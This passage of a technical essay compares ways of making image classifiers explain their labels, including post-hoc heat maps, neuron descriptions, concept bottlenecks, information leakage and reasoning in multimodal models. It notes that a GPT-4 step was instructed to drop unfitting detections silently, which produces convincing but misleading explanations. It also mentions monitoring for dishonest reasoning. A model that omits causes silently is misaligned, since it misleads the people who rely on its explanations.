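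TENet's slightly higher score suggests that learning 1,000 words did not wreck its ability to label. It doesn't show that the words left accuracy unharmed, let alone improved it, because Wang and colleagues used an older backbone and a different division of the photographs, with about 83,000 for training and 40,000 for testing. A modern backbone trained on 118,000 photographs ought to score higher than theirs, and its lead might have been larger without the words.

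Most later scores aren't useful for this purpose. *Multi-label Image Recognition by Recurrently Discovering Attentional Regions* (2017), for example, also starts from the top three labels but drops those with a probability below 0.5. This removes doubtful guesses that TENet has to make, which raises the share of labels that are correct. Wang and colleagues' own system scored 0.692, but it too could give fewer than three labels.

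### The missing experiments

Sipper reports no single-task baseline, so the paper doesn't show whether the words lowered label accuracy, raised it or made no difference. Switching off the word loss would have provided that baseline with no new data and almost no new code. Ten such runs would have been enough, because TENet's label scores vary little from run to run (a standard deviation of about 0.003 with ResNet-50). Comparing them with ten runs that included the words could have revealed a difference of half a percentage point.

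Sipper also did not test faithfulness. The word score, like the word loss, measures only agreement with captions, so a network could score well while basing its labels on something its words don't describe, such as the reeds behind the heron.

A smaller problem is that the scores may be too high. The paper reports testing only on the validation photographs. If the 200 preliminary experiments used them too, Sipper chose the backbones and settings partly by how well they did on the same photographs used for the final scores. With 5,000 photographs, the effect is probably slight.

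Sipper presents TENet as a basic model meant to emphasize the importance of coupling tasks with explanations. The paper lists improvements for later: better performance, other collections, video and audio, and "more substantive explanations". No published sequel seems to make these improvements or supply the missing baseline. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists four by Sipper and co-authors from 2023 to 2025 which, judging by their titles, are about attacks on AI models and how well models withstand them.

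## The case for explaining a finished classifier afterwards

Redesigning a network to explain itself can lower its accuracy, but post-hoc methods cannot, because they leave the classifier unchanged. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) report in *Grad-CAM* that the error rate of VGG-16, a standard classifier, rose from 30.4% to 33.4% when researchers rebuilt and retrained it to produce one kind of heat map. The Grad-CAM method makes heat maps for the original network, so the error stays at 30.4%. An organisation can also apply a post-hoc method to a model it already uses, with few or no human-written explanations.

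The best argument for the post-hoc approach is that it can explain a classifier's mistakes. If a classifier labels a turtle as a volcano, an annotator has no good reason to write down, yet something about the picture caused the error. Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026) add in *WeNLEX*, whose method works with either a finished classifier or one still in training, that classifiers differ in which pictures they get wrong. Human-written explanations for one model's errors would therefore not fit the next. To fix a classifier, an engineer most needs to understand its errors, and a post-hoc method can look for the causes of those errors in the model itself.

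### How LIME and Grad-CAM make heat maps

LIME needs to know nothing about the inside of the classifier. It divides a picture into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on each copy. Suppose the nature reserve's photograph of a heron had only two patches, and the classifier gave these results (the numbers are invented):

| Reeds | Bird | Probability of "heron" |
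|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 0.90 |
| grey | visible | 0.20 |
| visible | grey | 0.85 |
| grey | grey | 0.15 |

LIME then fits a simple formula to the results. Here the formula is

$$g = 0.15 + 0.70\,r + 0.05\,b$$

where $r$ and $b$ are 1 if the reeds and the bird are visible and 0 if they are grey. The reeds count fourteen times as much as the bird, so the heat map highlights the reeds.

For a real photograph with dozens of patches, no formula this simple fits every copy. LIME chooses the weights that minimise

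$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for copy $z$, $g(z)$ is the formula's prediction, and $\pi(z)$ makes copies that resemble the original count more. It also limits how many patches the formula can use. In 2016, this took about ten minutes per picture with a large network.

*Why Should I Trust You?* tests whether such maps can expose a bad classifier. The researchers deliberately trained one on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to tell the animals apart by the snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing the heat maps, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

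Grad-CAM uses the inside of the network. In a convolutional backbone such as ResNet-50, each feature starts out as a coarse grid of values, one for each region of the picture, and the backbone averages the grid to get the final feature. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the class score responds to each feature's grid, and calls this number $\alpha_k$ for feature $k$. In every region, it multiplies each feature's value $A_k$ by $\alpha_k$, adds up the results and replaces negative totals with zero:

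$$\text{map} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Bigr)$$

If a linear head follows the averaging, as in TENet, the $\alpha$ values are the head's weights for that class, apart from a constant factor. Grad-CAM can also map the score for a word, so one could map both TENet's label "cat" and its word "striped" and check whether the two maps cover the same part of the photograph.

Both methods show where the evidence is but not what it is. A highlighted patch of reeds might matter for its vertical lines, its colour or its texture. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" highlights the cat but doesn't make clear why the network predicted that variety. Some causes have no particular location. If a classifier labels every sepia photograph "retro", no selection of patches can explain the label, because the tint covers the whole image.

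In *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2025) show what words can add to heat maps. A classifier labelled a picture of a leatherback turtle "volcano", and the heat maps at best highlighted the turtle. Their method produced a sentence that mentioned "a bright red glow", which suggests that the picture's colour caused the mistake.

### Describing the neurons behind a label

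Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, get their words from the classifier's neurons, each of which responds to some visual pattern. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the ten neurons that contributed most to the label. A technique called layer-wise relevance propagation divides the class score among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this down through the network. If two neurons contributed 6 and 2 to a score of 8, they get 6 and 2, and the first neuron's 6 is then divided among the neurons that feed into it.
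2. Give each neuron a phrase. A program called MILAN collects the training pictures that activate the neuron most and describes the pattern, for example as "gushes of water".
3. Locate the pattern in the picture. The neuron's activation map records how strongly it responded in each place. The method divides the map into a 3 × 3 grid and keeps the cells where the response exceeded half its maximum, giving positions such as "bottom-right corner".
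4. Put the phrases and positions into a structured list, and have the language model GPT-4 turn the list into text.

The text for a photograph labelled "lakeside" mentioned water in the lower half and mountains in the upper half, but also "items with straight features", which few people would give as a reason.

To test faithfulness, the researchers asked people to read an explanation and choose up to five matching neurons from a list of MILAN's phrases. Switching off the neurons chosen from the pipeline's text changed the label for 66% of the pictures. The figure was about 20% when the text came from an image captioner or from a system trained on human explanations. The comparison is unfair to those two systems because the pipeline's text is made from the phrases on the list, which made it easy to match. The 66% is still good evidence that the pipeline's text pointed to neurons that affected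 the label.

In another test, people covered the parts of the picture that the text mentioned. This changed 88% of the labels when the text came from the pipeline, compared with 50% and 60% for the other systems. The pipeline's texts are longer, though, which may have led people to cover more. Ten raters, half of them researchers in explainable AI, gave the pipeline's explanations 3.0 out of 5 for overall quality and the other systems' explanations 2.0 and 2.2.

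The fourth step has a serious flaw, because the instructions tell GPT-4 to leave out any detected objects that do not fit the label and never to mention having done so. For the horse classifier that relied on a source tag in the corner, a neuron for printed text might have been at the top of the list, but GPT-4 would probably have dropped it as irrelevant to horses. Readers would then have seen a convincing explanation that omitted the real cause. GPT-4 can also add interpretations. In one explanation for "volcano", GPT-4 wrote that the model found a gusher of water "which could be interpreted as lava".

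In a separate check, people judged that 8% of the texts added information and that 44% omitted something important from the list. The researchers could easily fix this by showing readers the full list, which exists before GPT-4 receives it, or by deleting the instruction.

### Translating between words and features

MILAN describes neurons one at a time. Other methods try to connect words to the classifier's features directly, often using CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures paired with text. CLIP turns pictures and words into lists of numbers called embeddings, so that a picture and a suitable description have similar embeddings.

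Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023), in *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, explain a classifier as a whole instead of one prediction at a time. They first train a linear classifier on CLIP's picture embeddings. It has one weight for each number in an embedding, so its weights form a list of the same length as the embedding of a word. They then look for a mixture of words that comes as close as possible to that list:

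$$w \approx a_1 e_{\text{round}} + a_2 e_{\text{pointed}} + \dots + a_{14} e_{\text{high contrast}}$$

Here $w$ is the list of classifier weights, each $e$ is a word's embedding, and each $a$ is the amount of that word in the mixture. The 14 words are common adjectives in opposing pairs.

For breast masses, the strongest words for "malignant" were "asymmetric" and "large", and the strongest for "benign" were "round" and "symmetric", which agrees with medical knowledge. The words for skin lesions were also mostly sensible, but "asymmetric" counted towards "benign", although asymmetry is normally a warning sign. Twelve people without medical training sorted pictures of skin lesions with 52% accuracy, about chance, and reached 62% after reading the top words. The words did not significantly improve accuracy on breast masses.

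The method can also reveal shortcuts that no doctor would give as a reason. Doctors often mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, so the researchers added "marker" to the list. Its weight for "malignant" was similar to those of the other top words. Of the pictures that best matched "marker", 45% showed malignant lesions, compared with 32% of the rest.

However, the mixtures of words are poor approximations of the classifiers. Agarwal and colleagues measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. They got 0.11 for the breast classifier and 0.10 for the skin classifier. For a best-fitting mixture, the square of the similarity is the share of the classifier's weights, measured by squared length, that the words capture. Here that is about 1%. CLIP embeddings usually have 512 or 768 numbers, and fourteen random lists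 of that length would capture 2.7% or 1.8% on average (14/512 or 14/768). The words gave readers some useful clues about skin lesions, but they leave almost all of the classifier undescribed.

Agarwal and colleagues' method only works for classifiers built on a model like CLIP. Sammani and Deligiannis wanted a method for ordinary classifiers never trained with text. An ordinary classifier has a name for each class, and its head has a list of weights for each name. They trained a small network to predict the weights from the name, using the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, which took about ten seconds. The network can then produce weights for any phrase, such as "a bright red glow", as if the phrase were an extra class. Comparing these weights with a picture's features shows how well the phrase matches the picture.

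The method writes a sentence using a language model (GPT-2), which generates candidates for each next word, and steers it towards those that best match the features. It does this several times, then uses CLIP to choose the best sentence. The process takes about 35 seconds per picture.

Sammani and Deligiannis applied the method to 38 classifiers. One of the resulting sentences associated "jellyfish" with glowing, and most of the jellyfish in the training pictures do glow, so the classifier may have learned a shortcut. But the translation from words to weights is rough, and the sentence for a picture labelled "pill bottle" mentioned caffeine and garlic powder. In a test on pictures from 100 classes that the small network had not seen, ResNet-50 with the predicted weights picked the right class 33% of the time, and a stronger classifier did so 11% of the time. Both results are far above chance,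 since the classifiers had to choose from all 1,000 classes, but they are low enough that many errors are possible.

The evidence for faithfulness is also weak. The method beat systems trained on human explanations most clearly on a CLIP score, which measures how well the sentence fits the picture. But the method had already used that score to choose its sentences, and the score doesn't involve the classifier. Only one measure used the classifier's own features. It compared the features of the original picture with those of a picture generated from the sentence. On this measure, the method scored 0.708 for ResNet-50, while the other systems scored between 0.703 and 0.710. For some other classifiers it scored worse than all of them. Rio-Torto and colleagues add that the method cannot handle multi-label classification, so it would not work for a classifier like TENet's.

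### Ranking words by their effect

A phrase can match a picture's features yet describe something that did not affect the label, because the features also encode irrelevant details. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, criticise earlier methods for producing such phrases. One of these methods, Text-To-Concept, explained the label "cat" with the word "cushions". Their method, TEXTER, finds the six neurons that contributed most to the label, then generates an artificial picture that strongly activates them and looks for phrases that match it. For the same cat, TEXTER produced "whisker spots".

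The same researchers soon found this method too indirect, because the artificial picture can contain things that played no part in the decision. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) describes FaithTrace, which measures the effect of each phrase on the class score. It calculates which small change to the features would make the picture match the phrase better, and then how much that change would raise the score. With a linear head, this is each feature's change multiplied by the class's weight for that feature, added up over all the features.

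Suppose a classifier has two features, with weights of 3 and −1 for "brambling", a kind of finch (the numbers are invented). Matching "orange plumage" better means changing the features by 0.8 and 0.6, and matching "birdseed" better means changing them by 0.28 and 0.96. The effects on the score are

$$3(0.8) - 1(0.6) = 1.8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 3(0.28) - 1(0.96) = -0.12$$

So "orange plumage" supports the label and "birdseed" counts slightly against it, even if there is birdseed in the picture.

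In one test, a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron. The two older methods explained the mistake as "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", which could describe almost any bird. FaithTrace gave "wetland habitat", and most training pictures of little blue herons do show wetlands. No volunteer describing the jay would have given that reason. This real case resembles the invented one of the heron in the reeds.

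For each prediction, all the methods chose from the same 130 phrases, which two AI models had written to suit the label. The researchers scored each choice by its effect on the class score. FaithTrace picks the phrases with the largest effect, so it was bound to score highest. With ResNet-50, the top phrase from Text-To-Concept lowered the score of the class it was meant to explain in 39% of cases, and TEXTER's did so in 25%. A phrase picked at random lowered the score in 86% of cases, so either the classifier does not rely on most of the things one would expect, or the translation between text and features is poor. FaithTrace uses the same translation, so an independent test would be valuable, such as editing the wetland out of the jay picture and running the classifier again.

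### Explanations that ignore the model

A post-hoc explanation can look right and have little to do with the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for heat maps. One replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, and the other trains a network on randomly assigned labels. Neither resulting network has the original's knowledge of the classes, so a heat map that reflects that knowledge should change. Some kinds of heat map hardly changed, and the paper compares them to edge detection, which outlines the shapes in a picture without any training.

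*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that only two of the methods fully passed. Many produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero even when the network could only guess. Grad-CAM passed, but according to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), a more detailed version called Guided Grad-CAM failed both tests. Selvaraju and colleagues had created Guided Grad-CAM to show details that Grad-CAM could not, such as the stripes on the tiger cat. Those stripes may therefore reflect the picture more than how the network reached its label.

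Defenders can reply that the tests rule out particular methods, not the whole approach. They can also dispute the tests, because a good map and a useless one may both highlight the same object when a picture contains only one. Other researchers therefore reworked the test with pictures that combine several objects, and some methods that had failed the original version passed.

TENet's words would probably fail a similar test. Suppose someone shuffled the labels of its training photographs but kept the captions. The label head could then do no better than guess, but the words head could still learn to output "striped" and "sitting" for the right photographs, so the words would look as good as before.

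A related objection is that post-hoc methods disagree. For the jay, three methods gave different explanations of the same prediction. They could all be partly true, but someone who saw only "foraging behavior" would have no reason to suspect that the wetland influenced the prediction. Disagreement does at least show that something needs checking. Because the classifier is separate from the explanations, anyone can rerun it on altered pictures and test how well each explanation predicts its behaviour.

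### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues more generally that a separate explanation could replace the model if it matched the model everywhere, but must be wrong somewhere if it is simpler. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten, and the person reading it cannot tell which. Rudin concludes that people should use models they can understand directly for high-stakes decisions, and disputes the common belief that such models must be less accurate.

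*Why Should I Trust You?* had already acknowledged that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. Its method, LIME, is meant to be accurate only for pictures close to the one being explained. The researchers tested LIME on product-review classifiers that used at most ten words from each review, so they knew which words LIME should find. It found more than 90% of them on average. But those classifiers were simple enough to understand without LIME, and nobody has a list of the right answers for a deep image network.

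The better reply to Rudin is that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "The reeds mattered more than the bird" leaves out thousands of features, but it is true, and it gives the nature reserve a reason to collect photographs of herons elsewhere. Rudin's objection is strongest when someone has to rely on a single explanation, as a patient or a loan applicant does. It is weaker for engineers, who can look at hundreds of explanations and test the suspicious ones. The objection also applies to TENet's words, which play no part in choosing the label.

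In similar work on language models, Anthropic, an AI company, has trained its model Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, using a method called Natural Language Autoencoders. According to Anthropic, describing a model's workings in plain language makes it easier to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning. Even an incomplete description can serve this purpose if it gives people clues to follow up. A hospital could likewise use post-hoc explanations of an image classifier as one check among several. If it needs a guarantee that the stated reasons determined the label, it has to build the classifier differently.

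## The case for making the label depend on the words

A words-first classifier can give the hospital the guarantee it wants. If the classifier computes the label from the words alone, nothing can affect the label without first affecting a word. Supporters of this design hold that words explain a label only if the network computes the label from them. By that standard, TENet's words do not explain its labels.

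The design should also suit the nature reserve. If the reserve's network had to describe a bird's neck, bill and plumage and then choose a species from that description, no word would describe the reeds behind the heron, so the reeds would have no obvious way to affect the label. In practice, information that the words don't describe often affects the label anyway.

### From picture to concepts to label

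Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used concepts as the words. A concept here is a property from a fixed list, such as "black wings", and the network gives each one a score. One part of the network, $g$, turns the picture $x$ into concept scores, and a second part, $f$, turns the scores into a label:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

A developer can turn almost any network into a concept bottleneck by resizing one layer to output one number per concept and adding a loss for getting the concepts wrong. The training pictures need concept annotations as well as labels.

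Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in about 36,000 knee x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to recognise 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts for things like wing colour and beak shape. They trained the bottlenecks in three ways:

- Independent: $g$ learns to predict concepts from pictures, and $f$ separately learns to predict labels from the true concepts.
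- Sequential: $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from the scores that $g$ produces.
- Joint: both learn at once, by minimising the label loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss.

They compared these with a standard network trained only on labels and with a multi-task network that, like TENet, predicts labels and concepts side by side.

| Network | Typical error in knee grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds labelled wrongly |
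|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Multi-task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the knee images, the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and the sequential version matched the standard network using only a quarter of the training data. On the bird images, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, and the multi-task network did best.

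Knee grades suit a bottleneck because radiologists work them out from the same ten properties. Koh and colleagues also analysed a simplified case that suggests when concepts help. The picture is a list of $d$ numbers, each of the $k$ concepts is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise of variance $v_C$, and the label is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise of variance $v_Y$. As the training set grows,

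$$\frac{\text{excess error of independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of standard model}} \le \frac{(k/d)\,v_Y + v_C}{v_Y + v_C}$$

where excess error is the error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers and labels nine times as noisy as the concepts, the right side is (0.01 × 9 + 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.109, so the bottleneck has at most 11% of the standard model's excess error. With no more concepts than input numbers, the ratio can't exceed 1, but only because the label in this simplified case depends on nothing except the concepts. A real list may leave out something the label needs.

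Koh and colleagues also tried a post-hoc approach, reading the same concepts out of the standard network after training. On the bird images, this got 9% of the concepts wrong, compared with 3% for the bottlenecks. If people already know which concepts matter, it seems better to train the network on them than to hope it has learned them by itself.

The bird concepts have a weakness as explanations, though. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concepts, by majority vote. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow counted as having black wings, including one whose wings were out of sight. A network can learn to get such cases right by recognising the crow and then listing what crows have. It would then in effect be choosing the species before the concepts, even though the diagram shows the opposite order.

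### Correcting a concept

A bottleneck lets a user correct a concept and see what happens to the label. Suppose the nature reserve has one with two concepts, and it calculates the logit for "heron" as

$$z = -4 + 3 \times \text{long neck} + 3 \times \text{dagger-shaped bill}$$

The numbers in this example are invented. In one photograph a reed crosses the bill, so the network scores the neck 0.9 and the bill only 0.1. The logit is −4 + 2.7 + 0.3 = −1, which gives "heron" a probability of 27%. A warden who can make out the bill changes its score to 1, which raises the logit to 1.7 and the probability to 85%.

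Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by filling in the true concepts from their data. On the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Error on the bird task also fell substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of concepts, such as all the wing colours. These results are optimistic because the simulated corrections were always right, and a real person's might not be.

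Users can't fix a multi-task network's label by correcting its concepts, because the label doesn't depend on them. If the label head uses both the concepts and a direct path from the picture, a user can correct "dagger-shaped bill", but the original mistake may still affect the label through the direct path.

Correcting the concept scores can increase the label error even in a bottleneck with no second path. Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on knee X-rays with $\lambda$ set to 0.01, which gave concept errors little weight. Filling in the true concepts then slightly increased the label error, because the label part of the network had learned to use the scores for something other than the concepts they were named after.

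Koh and colleagues also tested a situation like that of the heron in the reeds. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto one kind of background, such as a forest path, for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network mislabelled 62.7% of the birds, and the bottlenecks between 48.2% and 49.6%. A concept like "black wings" belongs to many species, so it had appeared on many backgrounds during training and was harder to confuse with any of them. But the bottlenecks still got about half the birds wrong, and their concept errors were twice as high as on the ordinary photographs, probably because the backgrounds affected the concept scores. So even when a bottleneck guarantees that the label "heron" depends on the score for "long neck", that score may depend on something other than the neck.

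### Information that leaks through the concepts

The part of a concept bottleneck model that predicts the label usually receives a score for each concept, such as 0.93, rather than a yes or no. The exact scores can carry information unrelated to the concepts, a problem researchers call leakage.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They left every 4 and 5 out of the data, so the right answer for both concepts was always no. Answers that never change can't help separate odd from even, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

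They had trained the concept part first, without any information about odd and even numbers, so its training didn't reward passing on hints. But its scores still varied a little from picture to picture. The score for "is a 4" correlated strongly (−0.72) with the main way in which the pictures differ from one another, and the label part learned to use this.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives a formula for the amount of leakage:

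$$I(y;\hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

Here $c$ is the list of yes-or-no answers, $\hat{c}$ is the list of scores, and $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label $y$, measured in bits. In the digit experiment, the yes-or-no answers leave one bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. A classifier that is right 69% of the time leaves at most 0.89 bits, so at least 0.11 bits leaked.

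Joint training makes leakage worse, because a leak can lower the label loss. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with a task in which the label was whether at least two of three random numbers were positive. The bottleneck had only two concepts, which were whether the first number was positive and whether the second was. These two answers determine the label when they agree, but not when they differ, which happens in half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases. If one picks a random case of each kind and tries to tell which is the "yes", the answers differ in both cases for a quarter of the pairs, and one has to guess. The best possible success rate is therefore 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck achieved 0.999, so its scores for the first two numbers must have contained information about the third.

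Rounding every score to yes or no removes the decimals but may not solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of yes-or-no concepts with random, meaningless definitions captured more about the pictures than one might expect. Eight yes-or-no answers are enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code, and the bottleneck for birds had 112 concepts.

High accuracy on the concepts doesn't rule out leakage either. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test for leakage. The researcher predicts the label from only the least relevant concepts, then adds the others in order of increasing relevance. At each step, the learned scores should predict the label no better than the true answers do. If they predict it better, the average difference measures the leakage.

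Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, thinks trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a classifier that can use nothing else will do badly. With only 22 bird concepts, a strict bottleneck recognised 47.6% of the birds. Espinosa Zarlenga gave another model 500 unnamed numbers as well as the 22 concepts, and it recognised 73.3%. Users could still correct its concepts, because training also penalised it for labels that were wrong even after the true concepts had replaced the predicted ones. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well. For a typical species, about four of the five largest weights in one model were also among the five largest in the other.

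Most users of a bird-watching app would accept this trade, but it gives up the guarantee the hospital wanted. The extra 26 points come from unnamed numbers, and someone who sees the 22 concepts can't tell which labels depended on them. Comparing the weights doesn't resolve this, since hundreds of small weights can add up to more than five large ones.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leaks cannot fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse the model's label with the bird's actual species. Although twenty-two concepts can't fully explain what makes a bird a particular species, they do fully account for the label that a strict bottleneck gives, even when that label is wrong.

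### Sentences in place of a fixed list

A concept bottleneck's explanations can include only the concepts on its list. Yamaguchi and Nishida (2025), in *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, replaced the list with free text. Their network, the XBM, turns the picture into embeddings, generates a sentence from them, and passes the sentence to a classifier that chooses the label. The parts that process the picture and generate the sentence come from BLIP, a model that can already caption pictures, so nobody has to write explanations for the training data.

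Training this whole chain on labels alone makes the text unreadable, because the label loss does not measure readability. For a photograph of a yellow-bellied flycatcher, the network produced a long string of 2s, and for a lynx it repeated the word "when".

Explanation distillation provides one. A frozen copy of the original BLIP writes a reference caption for each training picture, and the network pays a penalty if it gives that caption a low probability:

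$$L = L_{\text{label}} - \lambda \log p(e_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

Here $e_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference caption and $\lambda$ is normally 0.1. If the network gives the next word of the caption a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.07 to the loss. If the probability is 0.01, it adds 0.46. This keeps the text close to normal captions but lets it change where that would help the classifier. For a photograph of a California gull, the network first wrote about "someone standing on a rock". After 40 passes through the training data, it wrote about "a seagull with a yellow beak".

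Yamaguchi and Nishida tested the XBM on three collections of similar-looking classes (aircraft, birds and cars) and on ImageNet. The figures are percentages of correct labels:

| Network | Aircraft | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP's picture encoder, trained on labels alone | 77.9 | 83.5 | 90.1 | 65.2 |
| Concept bottleneck with concepts from GPT-3 | 44.5 | 77.7 | 77.9 | 64.3 |
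| XBM | 74.1 | 81.0 | 89.5 | 67.8 |
| XBM without explanation distillation | 70.8 | 61.9 | 86.6 | 66.6 |

The XBM was 0.6 to 3.8 points less accurate than the labels-only network on the three specialised collections but 2.6 points more accurate on ImageNet. It was more accurate than the concept bottleneck on all four datasets.

The last row casts doubt on whether the label depends on the explanation. Without distillation, the text was gibberish, yet the network still recognised two thirds of the ImageNet pictures. If the label did depend on the text, the gibberish must have encoded information about the picture. A simpler possibility is that the classifier can label pictures largely without the text, because it also receives the image embeddings.

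Yamaguchi and Nishida ran two further experiments on how much the text matters. When they gave the classifier only the text, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.8% to 18.3%. When they kept the image embeddings but replaced the sentences for the bird pictures with random words, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 44.4%, which they take as evidence that the explanations are reliable. The text clearly had some influence, but 44.4% is about 90 times the accuracy of guessing among 200 species, and random words could confuse even a classifier that relied mainly on the picture. A more informative test would be to supply a fluent description of a different species and see whether the label changes to match.

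Replacing BLIP with LLaVA, a larger model, gave much better results. Three versions scored between 71.4% and 73.7% on ImageNet from the text alone, at most 1.9 points below the same versions with image embeddings. This is good evidence that free text can be a real bottleneck with little loss of accuracy.

Whether it is also a good explanation depends on what the text contains. The network can write the name of the class. If its sentence about a lynx includes the word "lynx", the part of the network that wrote the sentence has already chosen the class, and the classifier only has to copy it. The description of the gull comes close to this, since "seagull" rules out most other birds.

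### Reasoning in words before naming a class

Chatbots that accept pictures, known as multimodal language models, can also write about the picture before they name a class if a user asks them to reason step by step. Each word the model writes can influence the next, so the reasoning can affect the answer. However, the model can still use the picture when it answers, so the answer need not depend on the words alone. Comparing the model's accuracy with and without reasoning shows whether the reasoning helps or hurts.

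Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, made this comparison for five models. The models had to identify aircraft, flowers, cars and pet breeds without a list of options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Average of four collections, answer only | Average, with reasoning | Pets, answer only | Pets, with reasoning |
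|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 60.5 | 55.9 | 56.4 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 61.2 | 57.8 | 51.4 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.7 | 51.8 | 52.5 | 62.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 28.9 | 26.8 | 48.1 | 50.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 29.3 | 25.9 | 37.6 | 42.8 |

In Zhu and colleagues' results, reasoning raised every model's accuracy on pets by 2 to 10 points, which contradicts their statement that it lowered accuracy consistently across all the collections. The averages fell because most models did worse on the other three collections, sometimes by a lot. Qwen2-VL-2B, for example, fell from 82.6% to 56.8% on cars.

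They don't explain why pets are different. The difference may come partly from how the models phrase their answers. The labels for cars are long and exact, such as "2007 Dodge Dakota Club Cab", and Zhu and colleagues note that strict matching penalises a model that answers only "Dodge Dakota". A model that has just written several sentences might give a looser name for a car it has recognised. He, Geng and Peng (2026), in *Fine-R1*, avoided this problem by offering a list of options. Asking for step-by-step reasoning then made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which scored 74.7% without it and 74.8% with it. They used a different model and six collections, so this doesn't prove that phrasing caused the drop, but it suggests that reasoning need not damage recognition.

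### The length of the reasoning

Zhu and colleagues blame the length of the reasoning, and tested this with reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model produces several answers to each question and learns to favour those that earn a reward. They rewarded correct labels, and also rewarded reasoning whose length fell within a set range. Accuracy declined on every collection as they raised the range from 0–20 to 60–80. Even without a reward for length, the models' reasoning became shorter during training.

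These lengths are in characters, and eighty characters is about one ordinary sentence, so the experiment provides little evidence about long reasoning. It does suggest that even one sentence of explanation can lower accuracy. The final system of Zhu and colleagues scored 86.5% with reasoning and 85.2% without, but it received its length reward only when its reasoning had at most ten characters, enough for "long neck". This small advantage is therefore not evidence that a model can give a useful explanation without losing accuracy.

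The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. They trained one version of Qwen2-VL-2B on labels alone and another on labels and reasoning written by GPT-4o. The labels-only version scored 80.2% overall, compared with 72.0% for the other. Most of that difference came from cars, where the scores were 80.0% and 52.3%. On the other three collections, the average gap was only 1.6 points, and the two versions were nearly level on pets and flowers. An earlier system, trained with reinforcement learning, reasoned before answering and scored over 95% on cars, so cars can't be inherently unsuited to reasoning.

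In *Think or Not Think*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had already questioned whether reasoning is necessary. They first used reinforcement learning to train models to reason before classifying, which worked much better than supervised fine-tuning. The conference version, *To Think or Not To Think*, also describes training without reasoning, in which the model earns a reward when its answer equals the label. He, Tan and Peng (2026), in *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models*, say that training without reasoning can improve classification, especially with small models, and they adopted it as their default.

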